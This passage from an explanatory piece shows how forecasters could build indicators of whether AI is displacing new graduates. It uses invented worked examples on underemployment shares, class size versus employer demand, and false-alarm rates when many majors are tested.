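In the invented group of 100 graduates from the first section, 85 had jobs and 40% of those 85 were underemployed, so the share of all graduates who were employed and not underemployed is 0.85 × 0.60, or 51%. Unlike the unemployment rate, this share hardly changes when three job seekers give up or take café jobs. Unemployment and further study should appear beside it, because a fall in the share could also mean more graduates chose a master's degree.

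The next step is to compare the change in unemployment in exposed majors with the change in less exposed majors that have similar pay. A second comparison, with experienced graduates of the same majors, would help separate a problem for beginners from a slump across the field. Neither comparison fully removes the effect of remote work.

Forecasters should also count how many graduates get such jobs, because the share alone depends on the size of the class. In these invented cases, demand means the number of graduate jobs that employers offer:

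| | Graduates | In graduate jobs | Share in graduate jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Larger class, same demand | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Same class, lower demand | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Smaller class, lower demand | 80 | 50 | 63% |

The share falls equally in the second and third rows, but the number of graduates in such jobs falls only in the third, where employers want fewer people. When both fall, lower demand is the likely cause. The last row is harder to interpret because a smaller class could fill fewer jobs even if employers wanted just as many graduates. Computing may be in this position by 2028. Starting pay would then help show whether employers were short of applicants.

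Forecasters should choose the groups, the starting year and the size of change that counts as a warning before they see the results. If someone checks 73 majors separately and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^73, or about 98%. With a single comparison chosen in advance, the chance of a false alarm stays at 5%.

The warning threshold depends on the data. If the ACS reached about 3,500 new graduates in each exposure group and half of them had graduate jobs, the difference-in-differences would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. A change would have to exceed 3.3 points to be statistically significant, so 4 points would be a reasonable threshold. The 5.1-point gap that *The Economist* found in university surveys would exceed it, but that result depends heavily on using 2022 as the starting year. Forecasters could instead use the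 average of several earlier classes as the baseline, and test the threshold on past slumps as far as older surveys allow.

Suppose these changes produced an indicator that had a 70% chance of giving a warning if AI is displacing graduates and a 30% chance if it is not. A warning would raise the forecaster's probability of displacement from 30% to 50%, compared with 36% after a warning from the unemployment rate of computing graduates. Linking graduates' records to their employers' use of AI could reduce false alarms further.
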